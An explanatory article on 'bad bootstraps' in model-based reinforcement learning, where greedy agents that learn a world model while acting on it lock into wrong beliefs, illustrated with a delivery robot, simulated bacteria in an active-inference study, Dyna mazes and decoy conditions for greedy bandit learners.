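# Bad bootstraps in online model learning

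## Learning a world model while acting on it

A learning agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, can get stuck in a bad bootstrap when it learns how its world works while acting on what it has learned so far. Its early model may happen to be wrong in a way that steers the agent away from the experience that would correct it. The model and the agent's behaviour then settle together into a poor state, and more time does not help. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) named the problem in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, though control theorists, economists and statisticians had encountered it much earlier.

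The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a *state* (for a robot, say, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Some agents improve their policy directly from experience. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a *world model*, which predicts what follows an action in a given state, and uses it to choose its actions.

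Learning a model can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) compared several methods on a maze with 3,277 states. Q-learning, which has no model, needed 531,000 steps to settle on the best policy. Dyna, which learns a model as it acts and uses it to simulate extra experience between steps, needed 62,000. Dyna also used about six times as much computation, which is worthwhile if every real step costs money or wears out a machine. However, all the methods treated any state they had not yet visited as though it were the goal, which gave the agents a constant reason to explore.

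### Once round the loop

In *Learning Modular Robot Visual-motor Locomotion Policies*, Whitman and Choset (2022) taught robots with interchangeable legs and wheels to climb stairs by repeatedly learning a world model and acting on it. The program first moves the robots' joints at random in a physics simulator, which stands in for the real world, and records what happens. A neural network learns from these records to predict how the state changes after each action. The program then searches for the policy that earns the most reward according to the network's predictions. It runs that policy in the simulator, adds the new records to the old ones, refits the network, and starts another round. Twenty rounds took about eight and a half hours on a desktop computer.

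*Online model learning* means fitting a model to data that the agent gathers while already acting on that model. A *replay buffer* is a store of past experience that the learner trains on repeatedly.

A *greedy*, or *certainty-equivalent*, agent acts as if its current best estimate of the world were true and never explores on purpose. Kaelbling and colleagues described a version that recomputes the best policy from the latest model at every step. They said it makes very effective use of the available data but warned that it "still ignores the question of exploration". They had already described the danger in the simplest case, a row of gambling machines. Early bad luck can make the best machine look worse than a mediocre one, so the agent plays the mediocre one forever and the best one stays "starved of data".

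Suppose a delivery robot leaves a building by one of two doors and gets one try each morning. The left door opens on 60% of tries and the right door on 90%. On the first two mornings, the robot tries each door once. The left one opens and the right one sticks. The robot's model estimates the probability of an outcome by dividing the number of times it followed an action by the number of times the robot took that action. This is the standard method for small problems, according to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020). After two mornings, the model therefore gives the left door a 100% chance of opening and the right door a 0% chance.

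A greedy robot now goes left. Over the following weeks its estimate for the left door drifts down towards 60%, but it can never reach zero, because the robot has already recorded one success there. The robot therefore never tries the right door again. The chance of this unlucky start is 6% (0.6 × 0.1), and after it the robot misses a third of the successful exits it could have had.

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty, which Moerland and colleagues distinguish. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the world itself. The left door will stick on four mornings in ten however long the robot studies it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data, and more data can remove it. After a single try, nearly everything about the right door is epistemically uncertain. But a greedy agent treats an estimate of 0% the same whether it rests on one try or a thousand.

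### An objective that moves with the model

Fitting a model means making its average prediction error small, and a great deal turns on which average. For a model $\hat M$ that learns from the experience of a policy $\pi$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\hat M, \pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\mathrm{err}_{\hat M}(s,a).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\hat M}(s,a)$ is the distance between what the model predicts for action $a$ in state $s$ and what actually happens. The weight $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the *visitation distribution*, which gives how often that state and action occur when the agent follows $\pi$. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) uses an objective of this form. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

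If the policy never takes an action in some state, the weight there is zero, and the model can be as wrong as it likes at no cost. In the case of the two doors, the weight on "left" tends to one and the weight on "right" to zero. The loss shrinks towards nothing as the left-hand estimate approaches 60%, while the right-hand estimate stays wrong by ninety percentage points. The buffer offers no help either: its only record of the right door is a morning on which the door stuck, which is just what the model predicts. (A wrong model that predicts the results of its own policy exactly, when that policy is truly worse than another, is a *decoy*.)

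The weights also depend on the model the learner is fitting. Changing the model changes the best plan, and therefore where the agent goes and the weights in the sum. In practice the buffer mixes records from all the policies the agent has followed so far, so the weights are an average over its history and shift more slowly, but they are still zero wherever no policy has gone.

Rajeswaran and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. The policy player picks the policy that does best in the model; the model player picks the model that best fits the data from that policy. The game comes to rest when neither can do better alone, and it may have several such resting points, some much worse than others. The paper gives a bound on how far the policy at a resting point can fall short of the best policy. The bound adds up three things:

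- the planner's failure to find the best policy for the model;
- the model's error on the data from the agent's own policy;
- the difference between where the truly best policy would lead in the world and where the model predicts it would lead.

More computation reduces the planning error, and more data from the current policy reduces the model's error on that policy. Neither necessarily reduces the last item, the model's error on the best policy. The robot at the doors has a perfect plan for its model and, in time, predicts its own mornings almost perfectly, but its model still wrongly predicts that the best policy leads to a stuck door every day. The paper's main result, that the policy at equilibrium is near-optimal, therefore holds only where this last error is small. The paper attributes the error to the exploration problem and calls it unavoidable for anyone who wants the globally best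 policy.

Within a single round, all this is ordinary supervised learning, with states and actions as the inputs and the states that followed as the right answers. Between rounds, the agent's mistakes change the data it gets next, whereas a program learning to recognise animals from a fixed set of labelled photographs gets the same photographs whatever mistakes it makes. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, each action influences both the later states and what the agent observes from then on. The agent also sees only the result of the action it took, not what would have followed from another action.

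This weakens the usual safeguard of supervised learning, testing a model on examples held back from training. If the held-back examples come from the same buffer, they are weighted the same way as the training examples, and the robot's model would pass the test.

Reweighting the data after it has been collected is not enough either. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) is about world models that predict video. These models learn common combinations of scene and action well but extrapolate poorly to the rest. One of the paper's remedies gives rare combinations more weight in training, then shifts the weight towards the actions the planner favours. Another is to execute new actions, add the results to the data and retrain. Reweighting can make better use of a few examples, but it can't help with an action that has none. It would make matters worse for the right-hand door, because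 the only data there is from one misleading morning, which would then count for more.

### Why people accept the coupling

Gathering a broad set of data first, fitting the model once, and then planning avoids the loop, but the resulting performance guarantee can be weak. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) analyses this approach. The planned policy usually visits different states from the policy that gathered the data, and no one can know beforehand which ones, so the safest choice is often to sample all states and actions evenly. The guarantee then gets worse as the number of states and actions grows, and that number is enormous for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements.

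Much of that even coverage would be wasted. In an example from Rajeswaran and colleagues, a self-driving car does not need an accurate model of every way it might tumble and crash. Tschantz and colleagues make the same point about living organisms, which cannot model their whole environment. Random behaviour spreads observations over everything that can happen, so only a few cover the situations that good behaviour would lead to. Goal-directed behaviour concentrates observations on a small set of situations, which a simpler model can cover. If those are the situations good behaviour would lead to, the agent gets a better model from less data.

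Learning a model while acting on it can also produce a good cycle. Whitman and Choset's early policies performed well in the model but could do badly in the simulator. Running them produced data from the states they visited, so the model improved in those states and the next policy had better predictions to work with. Whitman and Choset call this a "virtuous cycle". *World-Gymnast* (2026) proposes the same alternation for robots that practise inside a learned video model, and calls it a data flywheel.

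Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, which had to hover and then fly a circling manoeuvre with its nose pointing inwards. They compared fitting the model once with refitting it every round, using three sources of exploratory data. Refitting worked better with every source. When hovering, it even outperformed the expert controller, because the model became accurate in the states that the learned policy visited.

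In every round of their loop, however, only half the data came from the current policy. The other half came from a fixed exploratory source, such as flights by the expert. The experiment also included an older method, by Abbeel and Ng, that used the expert only in the first round and relied on its own policies after that. It improved at first and then reached a plateau, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to the lack of exploration. This looks a lot like a bad cycle, and the main difference from the good cycle on the same helicopter was that it lacked a steady supply of data that the current policy had not chosen.

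Researchers who build far larger models describe similar dangers. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of world models for robots and other physical agents, lists ways such loops can reinforce their own failures. Coverage can narrow towards what the current model already renders well. A model that learns from its own measured errors can forget rare events and absorb the bias of the current policy. The survey doesn't report how often these failures occur.

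### The name, and two other bootstraps

Tschantz and colleagues use "bad-bootstrap" for a cycle in which an agent's early modeling errors become entrenched. At the start the agent has little data, so its model overfits: it fits chance patterns in those few observations as if they were regularities. It then predicts the consequences of actions badly. Actions based on these predictions produce a biased sample of the world, and refitting the model to that sample entrenches the error. The team studied this process in simulated bacteria, some of which fell into it when they pursued only their goal. The term presumably alludes to people lifting themselves by their own bootstraps, since the model has to improve using data that it helped to select.

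The word "bootstrap" is an unfortunate choice because it already had two technical meanings in related areas. In statistics, the bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from a single dataset, with replacement, fitting a model to each, and checking how much the models disagree. Moerland and colleagues list it among the ways to measure a world model's epistemic uncertainty, which makes it more of a help against bad bootstraps than a cause of them.

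In value learning, bootstrapping means updating one estimate from another. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward that follows an action. After one step, it moves this estimate towards $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the next state and action, and $\gamma$ discounts that estimate because the reward lies in the future. Errors can spread from estimate to estimate this way, which is a real problem but a different one from a bad bootstrap. The robot at the doors is in a bad bootstrap even though it never resamples its data or updates one estimate from another.

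### Model exploitation

Another problem, *model exploitation*, could easily be mistaken for a bad bootstrap. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find plans whose predicted reward is high only because the model is wrong. Ross and Bagnell explain that where data are scarce, the model may greatly overestimate the reward, and a policy that relies on the model will then head for those places. *World Models* (2026), a general survey, describes model exploitation as a central concern of the field.

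The two problems involve errors in opposite directions, and after its first two mornings the robot's model had one of each. Its estimate for the left door, 100%, was too high, but the robot acted on it and the estimate fell to the true value. Its estimate for the right door, 0%, was too low, and it stayed at 0% because the robot avoided that door. Acting on an overestimate tends to reveal the error, while an underestimate keeps the robot from collecting the data that would correct it. This is also why the exploitation in Whitman and Choset's early rounds did no lasting harm.

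That correction requires the agent to act in the real world and refit its model, which can be expensive, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that in a physical machine it could be catastrophic. A policy that practises inside a frozen model gets no such correction. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits, which is why World-VLA-Loop, a recent system for training robots, feeds the new policy's experience back into its model. By contrast, Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, learned its world model largely from existing video and action data, so the policy in training chose little of what the model learned from. Such an agent can still exploit its model's errors, but it has much less opportunity to cause them.

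## The bacterial simulation that named the problem

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds its way towards food using only two movements. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises ahead of it, it *runs*, or swims straight on. If the concentration falls, it *tumbles* and ends up facing in a random new direction. Tschantz and colleagues based their experiment on this behaviour, known as chemotaxis, because it is simple enough to let them inspect everything an agent had learned. They don't present their simulation as realistic biology. The abstract of their September 2019 preprint, posted seven months before the journal version, already contained the term "bad-bootstrap".

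At each step the simulated bacterium observes only whether the gradient is positive (it is facing the source of the chemical) or negative (it is facing away). It then either runs forward one unit or tumbles. It never finds out where it is, which way it points or where the source is. It can learn only how each action tends to change the sign of the gradient.

The right answers follow from the geometry. Running keeps the bacterium pointing the same way, so the sign changes only when it passes the source, which is rare. Tumbling picks a direction at random, and about half of all directions face the source.

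| Current gradient | Action | True chance that the next gradient is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Run | Close to 100% |
| Positive | Tumble | About 50% |
| Negative | Run | Close to 0% |
| Negative | Tumble | About 50% |

An agent with these four numbers in its model would run in positive gradients and tumble in negative ones, and so climb to the source.

### Beliefs stored as counts

The agent's world model is a 2 × 2 × 2 table of probabilities, covering two current gradients, two actions and two possible next gradients. Tschantz and colleagues call these probabilities the agent's beliefs, meaning only that they are numbers stored in a model.

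For each combination of gradient and action, the agent keeps two counts, $\alpha_{\text{pos}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{neg}}$, one for each possible result. Its estimate of the chance of a positive gradient is $\alpha_{\text{pos}}/(\alpha_{\text{pos}}+\alpha_{\text{neg}})$. Together the counts define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over the unknown probability. Counts of 1 and 1 give an estimate of 50%, and so do counts of 100 and 100. But with the small counts almost any true value is plausible, while with the large ones only values near 50% are. One more positive result would move the first estimate to 67% and the second to 50.2%. The counts therefore record epistemic uncertainty, which the delivery robot at the two doors ignored when it divided successes by tries.

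Every agent starts with random beliefs. After each step it adds only 0.001, instead of 1, to the count for the transition it just observed. Tschantz and colleagues chose this small learning rate so that the model would change much more slowly than the agent's estimate of the current gradient.

### Four rules for choosing an action

The agents choose between running and tumbling by a score from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as ways of minimising a single quantity, free energy. The score for a candidate action $u$ is its *expected free energy*, $G(u)$. Lower is better, so it is easier to read with the sign reversed:

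$$-G(u) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(\theta \mid s,o,u) - \ln Q(\theta)\big]}_{\text{information gain}} + \delta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{preference}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the table of transition probabilities, and $s$ and $o$ are the gradient and the observation at the next step. $Q(\theta)$ is the agent's current beliefs about the table, and $Q(\theta \mid s,o,u)$ is what those beliefs would be after the agent took action $u$ and observed the result. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the results that the agent's own model predicts.

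The first term is the *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects the action to reduce its uncertainty about the model. The agent approximates it from the reciprocals of the counts, so an action with smaller counts has a higher information gain.

The second term measures how well the expected observation fits the agent's goal. In active inference, goals are expressed as probabilities. $P(o)$ gives positive gradients a high probability from the start, and the agent then acts to make them common. Tschantz and colleagues compare this to an organism that expects a blood temperature of 37 °C and acts to keep it there. The term plays the same role as predicted reward in reinforcement learning. They fixed $\delta$, its weight relative to information gain, at 1/10.

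A fuller version of the formula also rewards an action for reducing uncertainty about the current state. The simulation leaves that part out because its agents always observe the gradient correctly.

They compared agents that gathered their data under four rules:

- goal-seeking agents used only the preference term;
- information-seeking agents used only the information gain;
- combined agents used both, which is the full expected free energy;
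- random agents ignored the score.

The goal-seeking agent is therefore greedy: its counts influence its choice only through the estimates they produce.

### More than a third never learned to climb

Tschantz and colleagues first measured how well the learned models worked. For each rule and each length of training, they trained 300 models. They then placed an agent with each model 400 units from the source, gave it 1,000 steps, and recorded its final distance from the source. They switched learning off and had every agent follow the combined rule, so any difference in the results had to come from the models. They used the combined rule because an agent that acts at random, or only for information, has no reason to approach the source.

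Models from the combined, information-seeking and random agents improved with training, and the combined rule needed the fewest steps. Models from goal-seeking agents barely improved on untrained ones, however long the training lasted. (Untrained models did a little better than standing still, since some random tables happen to support climbing.)

Slow learning could have explained this, so a second experiment gave the agents 4,000 steps to learn. To pass a 1,000-step test, again under the combined rule, an agent only had to get more than 50 units closer to the source. Every model from the other three kinds of agent passed, but 36% of the goal-seeking agents' models failed. Tschantz and colleagues then extended the learning to 10,000 steps and got the same result.

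The 36% includes only outright failures. An agent that drifted 60 units closer would have passed, and the poor average distances in the first experiment suggest that some of the successes were weak.

### Inside a failed model

Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models, picked at random. In that model, running in a positive gradient was less likely than tumbling to lead to another positive gradient. So when a tumble happened to leave the agent facing the source, it tumbled again. It never ran in a positive gradient, so it never observed anything that would have raised its estimate for running.

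For example, suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 30% for running in a positive gradient and 80% for tumbling. It tumbles, and the tumbling estimate drifts down to its true value of 50%, where it stops. Running still looks worse at 30%, so the agent never tries it. Now suppose the running estimate starts at 60%. The tumbling estimate eventually drops below 60%, so the agent runs, and the good results keep it running. A low estimate for running is also harmless if the estimate for tumbling is even lower, because the agent then runs from the start.

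So two conditions trap a goal-seeking agent. Its estimate for running must be below 50%, the true value of tumbling, and it must also be below its own starting estimate for tumbling. If the starting estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent always takes the action it rates higher, the chance that both conditions hold is

$$\int_0^{1/2} (1-x)\,dx = \tfrac{3}{8} = 37.5\%,$$

where $x$ is the estimate for running and $1-x$ is the chance that tumbling starts higher. This is remarkably close to the 36% in the experiment. Some of the match may be luck, as it depends on how the random beliefs are spread and leaves out the switch to the combined rule during testing. But it suggests that this one mistaken comparison could account for nearly all the failures.

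The equivalent mistake in a negative gradient does not trap the agent, because it makes the agent overrate running. The error shrinks as the agent runs, like the error in the robot's estimate for the left door, and eventually the agent rates tumbling higher.

### How the combined rule escapes

In another trial, Tschantz and colleagues gave a randomly chosen bad model to an agent that followed the combined rule and kept learning. They tracked both terms of each action's score.

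At first, running and tumbling offered the same information gain, but the model predicted more positive gradients from tumbling, so tumbling had the higher total score and the agent tumbled. Each tumble added a little to the counts for tumbling and left less to learn from the next one, so tumbling's score slowly fell. The score for running didn't change, because the agent had learned nothing new about running. After about 900 steps, tumbling's score fell below running's, and the agent ran.

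The information gain from running then began to fall as well. But the agent had also learned from its runs that running in a positive gradient almost always leads to another positive gradient, so the preference term for running rose sharply and the agent kept running. It never resolved all its uncertainty about tumbling, because by then it preferred running.

The equal start is a little surprising, because a model that came straight from thousands of goal-seeking tumbles should have had larger counts for tumbling than for running. The trial presumably began with the mistaken probabilities but fresh counts. If so, it shows the agent escaping a mistake while it was still unsure about both tumbling and running. An agent that had already tumbled thousands of times might have switched sooner, because it would have had less left to learn from tumbling.

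The formula also shows when an agent will *not* escape. Write $I$ for the information gain of an action and $V$ for its preference term. The agent runs when

$$I_{\text{run}} - I_{\text{tumble}} > \delta\,(V_{\text{tumble}} - V_{\text{run}}).$$

Tumbling can only reduce $I_{\text{tumble}}$ towards zero, so the left side can never exceed $I_{\text{run}}$, which stays constant until the agent runs. If the right side settles above that value, the agent tumbles forever, just like a goal-seeking agent. This can happen because $\delta$ is large, or because the agent starts with large counts behind its low estimate for running, so that under its model there is little to learn from running. An information term therefore prevents a bad bootstrap only if it is large enough to outweigh the mistake.

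The weight of 1/10 therefore matters a great deal, and Tschantz and colleagues set it by hand. They call it artificial and explain that it keeps the two terms in the same range. They add that giving the agent less sharply peaked preferences would have had the same effect, but someone would have had to choose those too. Active inference conveniently puts goals and information into a common unit, but they acknowledge that whether it solves the balancing problem in practice is still open.

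### Accurate about its own actions

A natural way to look for a bad model is to measure its accuracy. Tschantz and colleagues measured it in two ways and got opposite results.

First they compared each learned table with a "true" one, the table that an agent would learn from unlimited data on every gradient and action. Random and information-seeking agents had the most accurate models, and goal-seeking agents had the least accurate. The combined agents were the best climbers, but their models were also significantly less accurate than those of the random and information-seeking agents.

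Then they distinguished *active accuracy*, how well a model predicts the results of the actions its own agent chooses, from *passive accuracy*, how well it predicts the results of random actions. After 300 steps of learning, each agent spent another 1,000 steps making both kinds of prediction. The goal-seeking agents had the lowest error on their own actions. The information-seeking agents had the highest, because they kept choosing the actions whose results they could predict least well. The combined agents were in between. The two measures were the same for random agents, since their own actions were random.

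This test measures error as the difference between the agent's predicted probability and the true one, so aleatoric uncertainty does not count against the model. An agent that only tumbles can get a near-perfect active score by learning that tumbling works half the time. Trapped agents and successful climbers can both do well on this measure, and the published averages mix the two. High active accuracy is therefore not evidence that an agent has escaped a bad bootstrap. A test set drawn from the agent's own replay buffer has the same limitation.

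The agents' recorded experience explains the low overall accuracy. Over 1,000 learning steps, random and information-seeking agents spread their experience across all the common transitions. The goal-seeking and combined agents had far more experience of one transition, running in a positive gradient and finding it still positive. They learned much less about the other three combinations of gradient and action. The combined agents learned substantially more about running in a positive gradient than any other group, while the goal-seeking agents learned only about as much as the random ones.

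When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preferences so that agents sought negative gradients, the skew reversed, and the goal-seeking and combined agents learned mostly about running in negative gradients. The random and information-seeking agents learned the same things as before.

Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether the skewed models were simpler. Once the agents had learned for 500 steps and acted for 500 more, the researchers removed each parameter in turn and calculated whether the model then explained the data better, allowing for its complexity. If it did, the parameter was redundant. The combined agents had the most redundant parameters, followed by the goal-seeking ones. The researchers count a model with more redundant parameters as simpler, assuming that an agent can and should delete them. But simplicity has the same weakness as active accuracy, because an agent that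 only tumbles doesn't need a detailed model of running.

Tschantz and colleagues conclude from these results that agents face what they call an "explore-constrain" dilemma. Textbooks describe a trade-off between exploring to gain knowledge and exploiting that knowledge to gain reward. The researchers point out that exploiting also constrains which situations the agent learns about, and these may be the right ones or the wrong ones. They expect the same trade-off in any kind of model-based reinforcement learning.

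A narrow model is a disadvantage if the goal changes later, because an agent that has learned almost only how to run up the gradient knows little about running down it. The paper acknowledges this problem and leaves it to future work.

They go further and argue that their agents succeed "*because of*" their inaccurate models, but this argument is weaker. The inaccuracy they have in mind is mainly the built-in expectation of positive gradients, which is false until the agent acts to make it true. Most people would call that a goal. There is no evidence in the experiment that wrong transition probabilities helped any agent climb. The combined agents gained by not spending steps on transitions they did not need.

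### Random action worked too

All the random agents also avoided the trap, even though they had no information term, and their models were as accurate as those of the information-seeking agents. On this evidence, any kind of exploration could remedy a bad bootstrap.

Tschantz and colleagues reply that the task is too small to show the difference. It has so few possible transitions that random action covers them all quickly and may be close to the best way to explore. They therefore ran another experiment, described in an appendix, with a high-dimensional state space. In that experiment, the information-seeking agents learned considerably more accurate models than the random ones.

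That answers part of the objection by showing that directed exploration can beat random exploration when there is more to explore. But the experiment compared only those two rules, and only on model accuracy. It didn't test whether goal-seeking agents get trapped more often in a larger world, or whether combined agents still escape. Tschantz's doctoral thesis, *From Bayesian principles to Bayesian processes* (2023), later described a scaled-up active-inference agent that explored efficiently and needed less experience than the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

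The experiment omits the most obvious rival, *ε-greedy*, in which an agent seeks its goal most of the time and occasionally acts at random. Including it would have been informative and taken little compute. The rule is among the oldest remedies in reinforcement learning. Tschantz and colleagues accept that it might help against bad bootstraps but doubt that it would work well in complex environments. They also mention replaying stored experience as a way to loosen the coupling. It isn't obvious how well ε-greedy would have done even here. A goal-seeking agent that chose at random on one step in twenty would run about 100 times in 4,000 steps. At 0.001 per transition, those runs would add a tenth of a count, which may not be enough to overturn a firmly learned mistake.

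### Did the agents choose or sample?

Tschantz and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to choose an action, and whether the goal-seeking agents explored at all depends on which one was used. In the main text, the agent executes whichever action has the higher probability. In the methods section's pseudocode, it *samples* an action, so if running has a probability of 30%, the agent runs three times in ten. Sampling is a form of exploration, because a goal-seeking agent would sometimes run in a positive gradient, whatever its model predicted, and could then discover its mistake.

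The results fit the first description much better. In the escape trial, the agent tumbled for 900 steps in a row and gained no information about running. If it had sampled its actions with even a 1% chance of running at each step, the odds of such a streak would have been about one in 8,500. The real chance of running would have been far higher than 1%, because the two scores gradually converged, and sampling between equal scores gives each action a 50% chance. The three-eighths calculation also assumes that agents always take the higher-rated action. The trap in this experiment therefore most likely affects strictly greedy agents, and a little randomness in their choices might have made it easier to escape. Tschantz and colleagues have made their code public, so anyone can run the experiment with greedy choice and with sampling.

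### One step ahead, a thousandth at a time

The agents scored each action by looking only one step ahead, which limits how far the results carry over to other problems. One step is enough for a bacterium that sees at once whether a run has kept the gradient positive. It would not be enough if the information lay several steps away. If the delivery robot had to walk down a familiar corridor to reach the door it knows little about, the first step would teach it nothing, so a one-step score would give it no reason to set out. Tschantz and colleagues note that their method also works for sequences of actions, but they did not test any in these simulations.

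Because the learning rate was 0.001, the agent added less than one full count in total during the 900 steps before it escaped. An agent that counted every transition in full would have added as much from a single tumble. The 900 steps are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an information term frees an agent in general.

The learning rate matters less for the lock-in itself, because an agent that never runs in a positive gradient adds nothing to those counts, whatever the rate. Slow learning could have delayed some agents that were escaping the lock-in, such as those with a running estimate just above 50%, but then fewer agents should have failed with 10,000 steps than with 4,000, and that did not happen.

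### A beam that learns where to put its load

A similar pattern appeared in a recent simulation with a learning rate 600 times higher. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of a one-kilogram load on a metre-long aluminium beam. The agent could move the load to any of ten positions, and its goal was to bend the beam as much as possible. The best position depended on whether the beam was clamped at the left end, the right end or both. The clamping changed at random, and the agent had to infer it from three noisy sensors. This agent already knew how its actions moved the load, but it had to learn what the sensors would show for each combination of position and clamping.

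One version of the agent pursued only its goal while it learned. At first it did as well as the full active-inference agent or better, which Torzoni and colleagues attribute to the task being simple and to some lucky exploration. It then settled on a less effective strategy. The full agent spent its first steps exploring, turned to its goal as its uncertainty fell, and finished about 15% ahead on average over 100 runs.

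The early lead shows why a goal-seeking agent can look like the better design in a short trial. The eventual loss was much milder than in the bacterial simulation, possibly because the clamping kept changing, so no single position looked best for long and even the goal-seeking agent had to move the load around. Averages can't show whether a few runs failed badly or most fell slightly short, and Torzoni and colleagues did not count trapped agents.

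In a second, harder task, the agent adjusted the stiffness of a frame to damp its vibrations, using as little stiffness as possible, while the load shifted between three places. The full agent again performed best, this time over 50 runs. It also learned to tell the three load positions apart nearly as well as an agent that learned from purely random actions, which did best on that measure. As in the bacterial experiment, all the alternatives were versions of the same framework with something removed or replaced with randomness, and none was a goal-seeking agent with a little randomness added.

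## Which wrong models survive their own data

The delivery robot and the trapped bacteria corrected their overestimates but not their underestimates, because they avoided the actions they underrated. Wrong models are therefore most likely to survive when they are pessimistic about actions the agent doesn't take.

### A blocked path and a shortcut

Around 1990, Sutton, who invented Dyna, tested both kinds of error in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* by changing a maze while his agents were using it. An agent earned a reward of 1 at the goal, then went straight back to the start. The plain version, Dyna-Q, stored a value for each action in each square and took the action with the highest value. It took ten simulated steps for every real one. Dyna-Q+ added a bonus for actions the agent had not tried for a long time.

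In the blocking experiment, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path to the goal. Sutton then blocked that path and opened a longer one. The agents' models still contained the short path, so the agents overestimated its value. They walked into the new barrier, recorded that they had not moved, and stopped planning routes through it. Over 50 runs, both versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps.

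In the shortcut experiment, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one while leaving the long one open. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but plain Dyna-Q stayed on the long path for the rest of the experiment because its model still had a wall where the shortcut had opened. Every trip along the long path matched the model's predictions, so nothing prompted the agent to change its model or its path.

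More planning would not have helped, because each simulated step relied on the same outdated model. Occasional random steps would not have helped much either if the gap was several squares off the usual route. An agent that moves in a random direction on one step in ten takes any particular unpromising step 2.5% of the time, and five particular ones in a row about once in 100 million attempts.

Sutton also tested an older design, Dyna-AHC, which stored its policy separately from its values. It received almost no reward after he blocked the short path, presumably because its policy changed only gradually. So even an overestimate can do lasting damage if the agent is slow to act on the correction.

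### What makes a model a decoy

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found the exact condition under which a greedy learner can get stuck forever. They start with *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward.

The agent doesn't know the average reward of each arm, but it knows a set of candidates, $\mathcal{F}$. Each candidate $f$ is a list of average rewards, one per arm, and the true list $f^*$ is in the set. The greedy learner starts with warm-up data that it did not choose. In each later round, it finds the candidate that best fits all its data so far and picks the arm with the highest average reward in that candidate.

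The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the reward an agent has missed by not always picking the best arm $a^*$:

$$R(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(f^*(a^*)-r_s\big),$$

where $r_s$ is the reward in round $s$. The delivery robot at the left-hand door misses 0.3 successful exits a morning on average, so its expected regret grows in a straight line for as long as it stays there. If an agent makes mistakes more and more rarely, its regret grows ever more slowly and its average loss per round shrinks to zero. Slivkins and colleagues count straight-line growth as failure and anything slower as success.

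In a bandit, a decoy is a candidate $f_{\text{dec}}$, with best arm $a_{\text{dec}}$, for which

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*).$$

The equality means that the decoy correctly predicts the average reward of the arm it ranks highest, so playing that arm never shows that the decoy is wrong. The inequality means that this arm's true average reward is lower than the best arm's.

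These two conditions explain the asymmetry between overrating and underrating. The decoy ranks $a_{\text{dec}}$ above every other arm, including the truly best one, so

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a^*)<f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*).$$

Every decoy therefore underrates the best arm. It may overrate some other arms, but never by enough to make the agent try them.

A problem is *self-identifiable* if it has no decoys. In such a problem, once the agent knows the true average of any inferior arm, every candidate that agrees with that average ranks some other arm higher. Suppose the delivery robot knew that the two doors' chances of opening add up to 150%. If it learned that the left door opens on 60% of tries, it would know that the right door opens on 90% without trying it. If the robot didn't know the total, a model that gives the left door 60% and the right door 0% would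 be a decoy.

Treating each route through Sutton's maze as an arm gives the same division. Once the shortcut was open, the old model became a decoy, because its best route still led to the goal in exactly the predicted number of steps. The blocked path did not create a decoy, because the old model's best route no longer worked. (The theorems below assume a world that doesn't change, so they apply only to what happens after each change.)

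### Why decoys decide the outcome

Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner succeeds whatever its warm-up data if, and only if, the problem has no decoys. Without decoys, its expected regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)]\le T_0+\Big(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\Big)^{2}\cdot O(\log t),$$

where $T_0$ is the number of warm-up rounds. $\Gamma$ is the smallest gap between the truth and any other candidate on an arm where they differ. $O(\log t)$ means "at most a constant times the logarithm of $t$", so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles that part of the bound.

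To see why, suppose the agent keeps picking an inferior arm. Its average reward from that arm settles near the true value, and once the average is within $\Gamma/2$ of that value, only candidates with exactly the right value for the arm still fit the data. Since there are no decoys, all of those candidates rank another arm higher, so the agent stops picking the inferior arm. The full proof also has to show that data from the other arms can't bring back a candidate with the wrong value.

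If there is a decoy and the warm-up data consist of one sample from each arm, then with some probability $p_{\text{dec}}>0$ the greedy learner picks the decoy's arm in every later round. This happens if the warm-up samples from all the other arms land near the decoy's values and the running average for the decoy's own arm always stays near its true value. Each event has positive probability, and they are independent because they involve different arms, so both occur together with positive probability. Expected regret therefore grows in each later round by at least $p_{\text{dec}}$ times the gap between the best arm and the decoy's arm.

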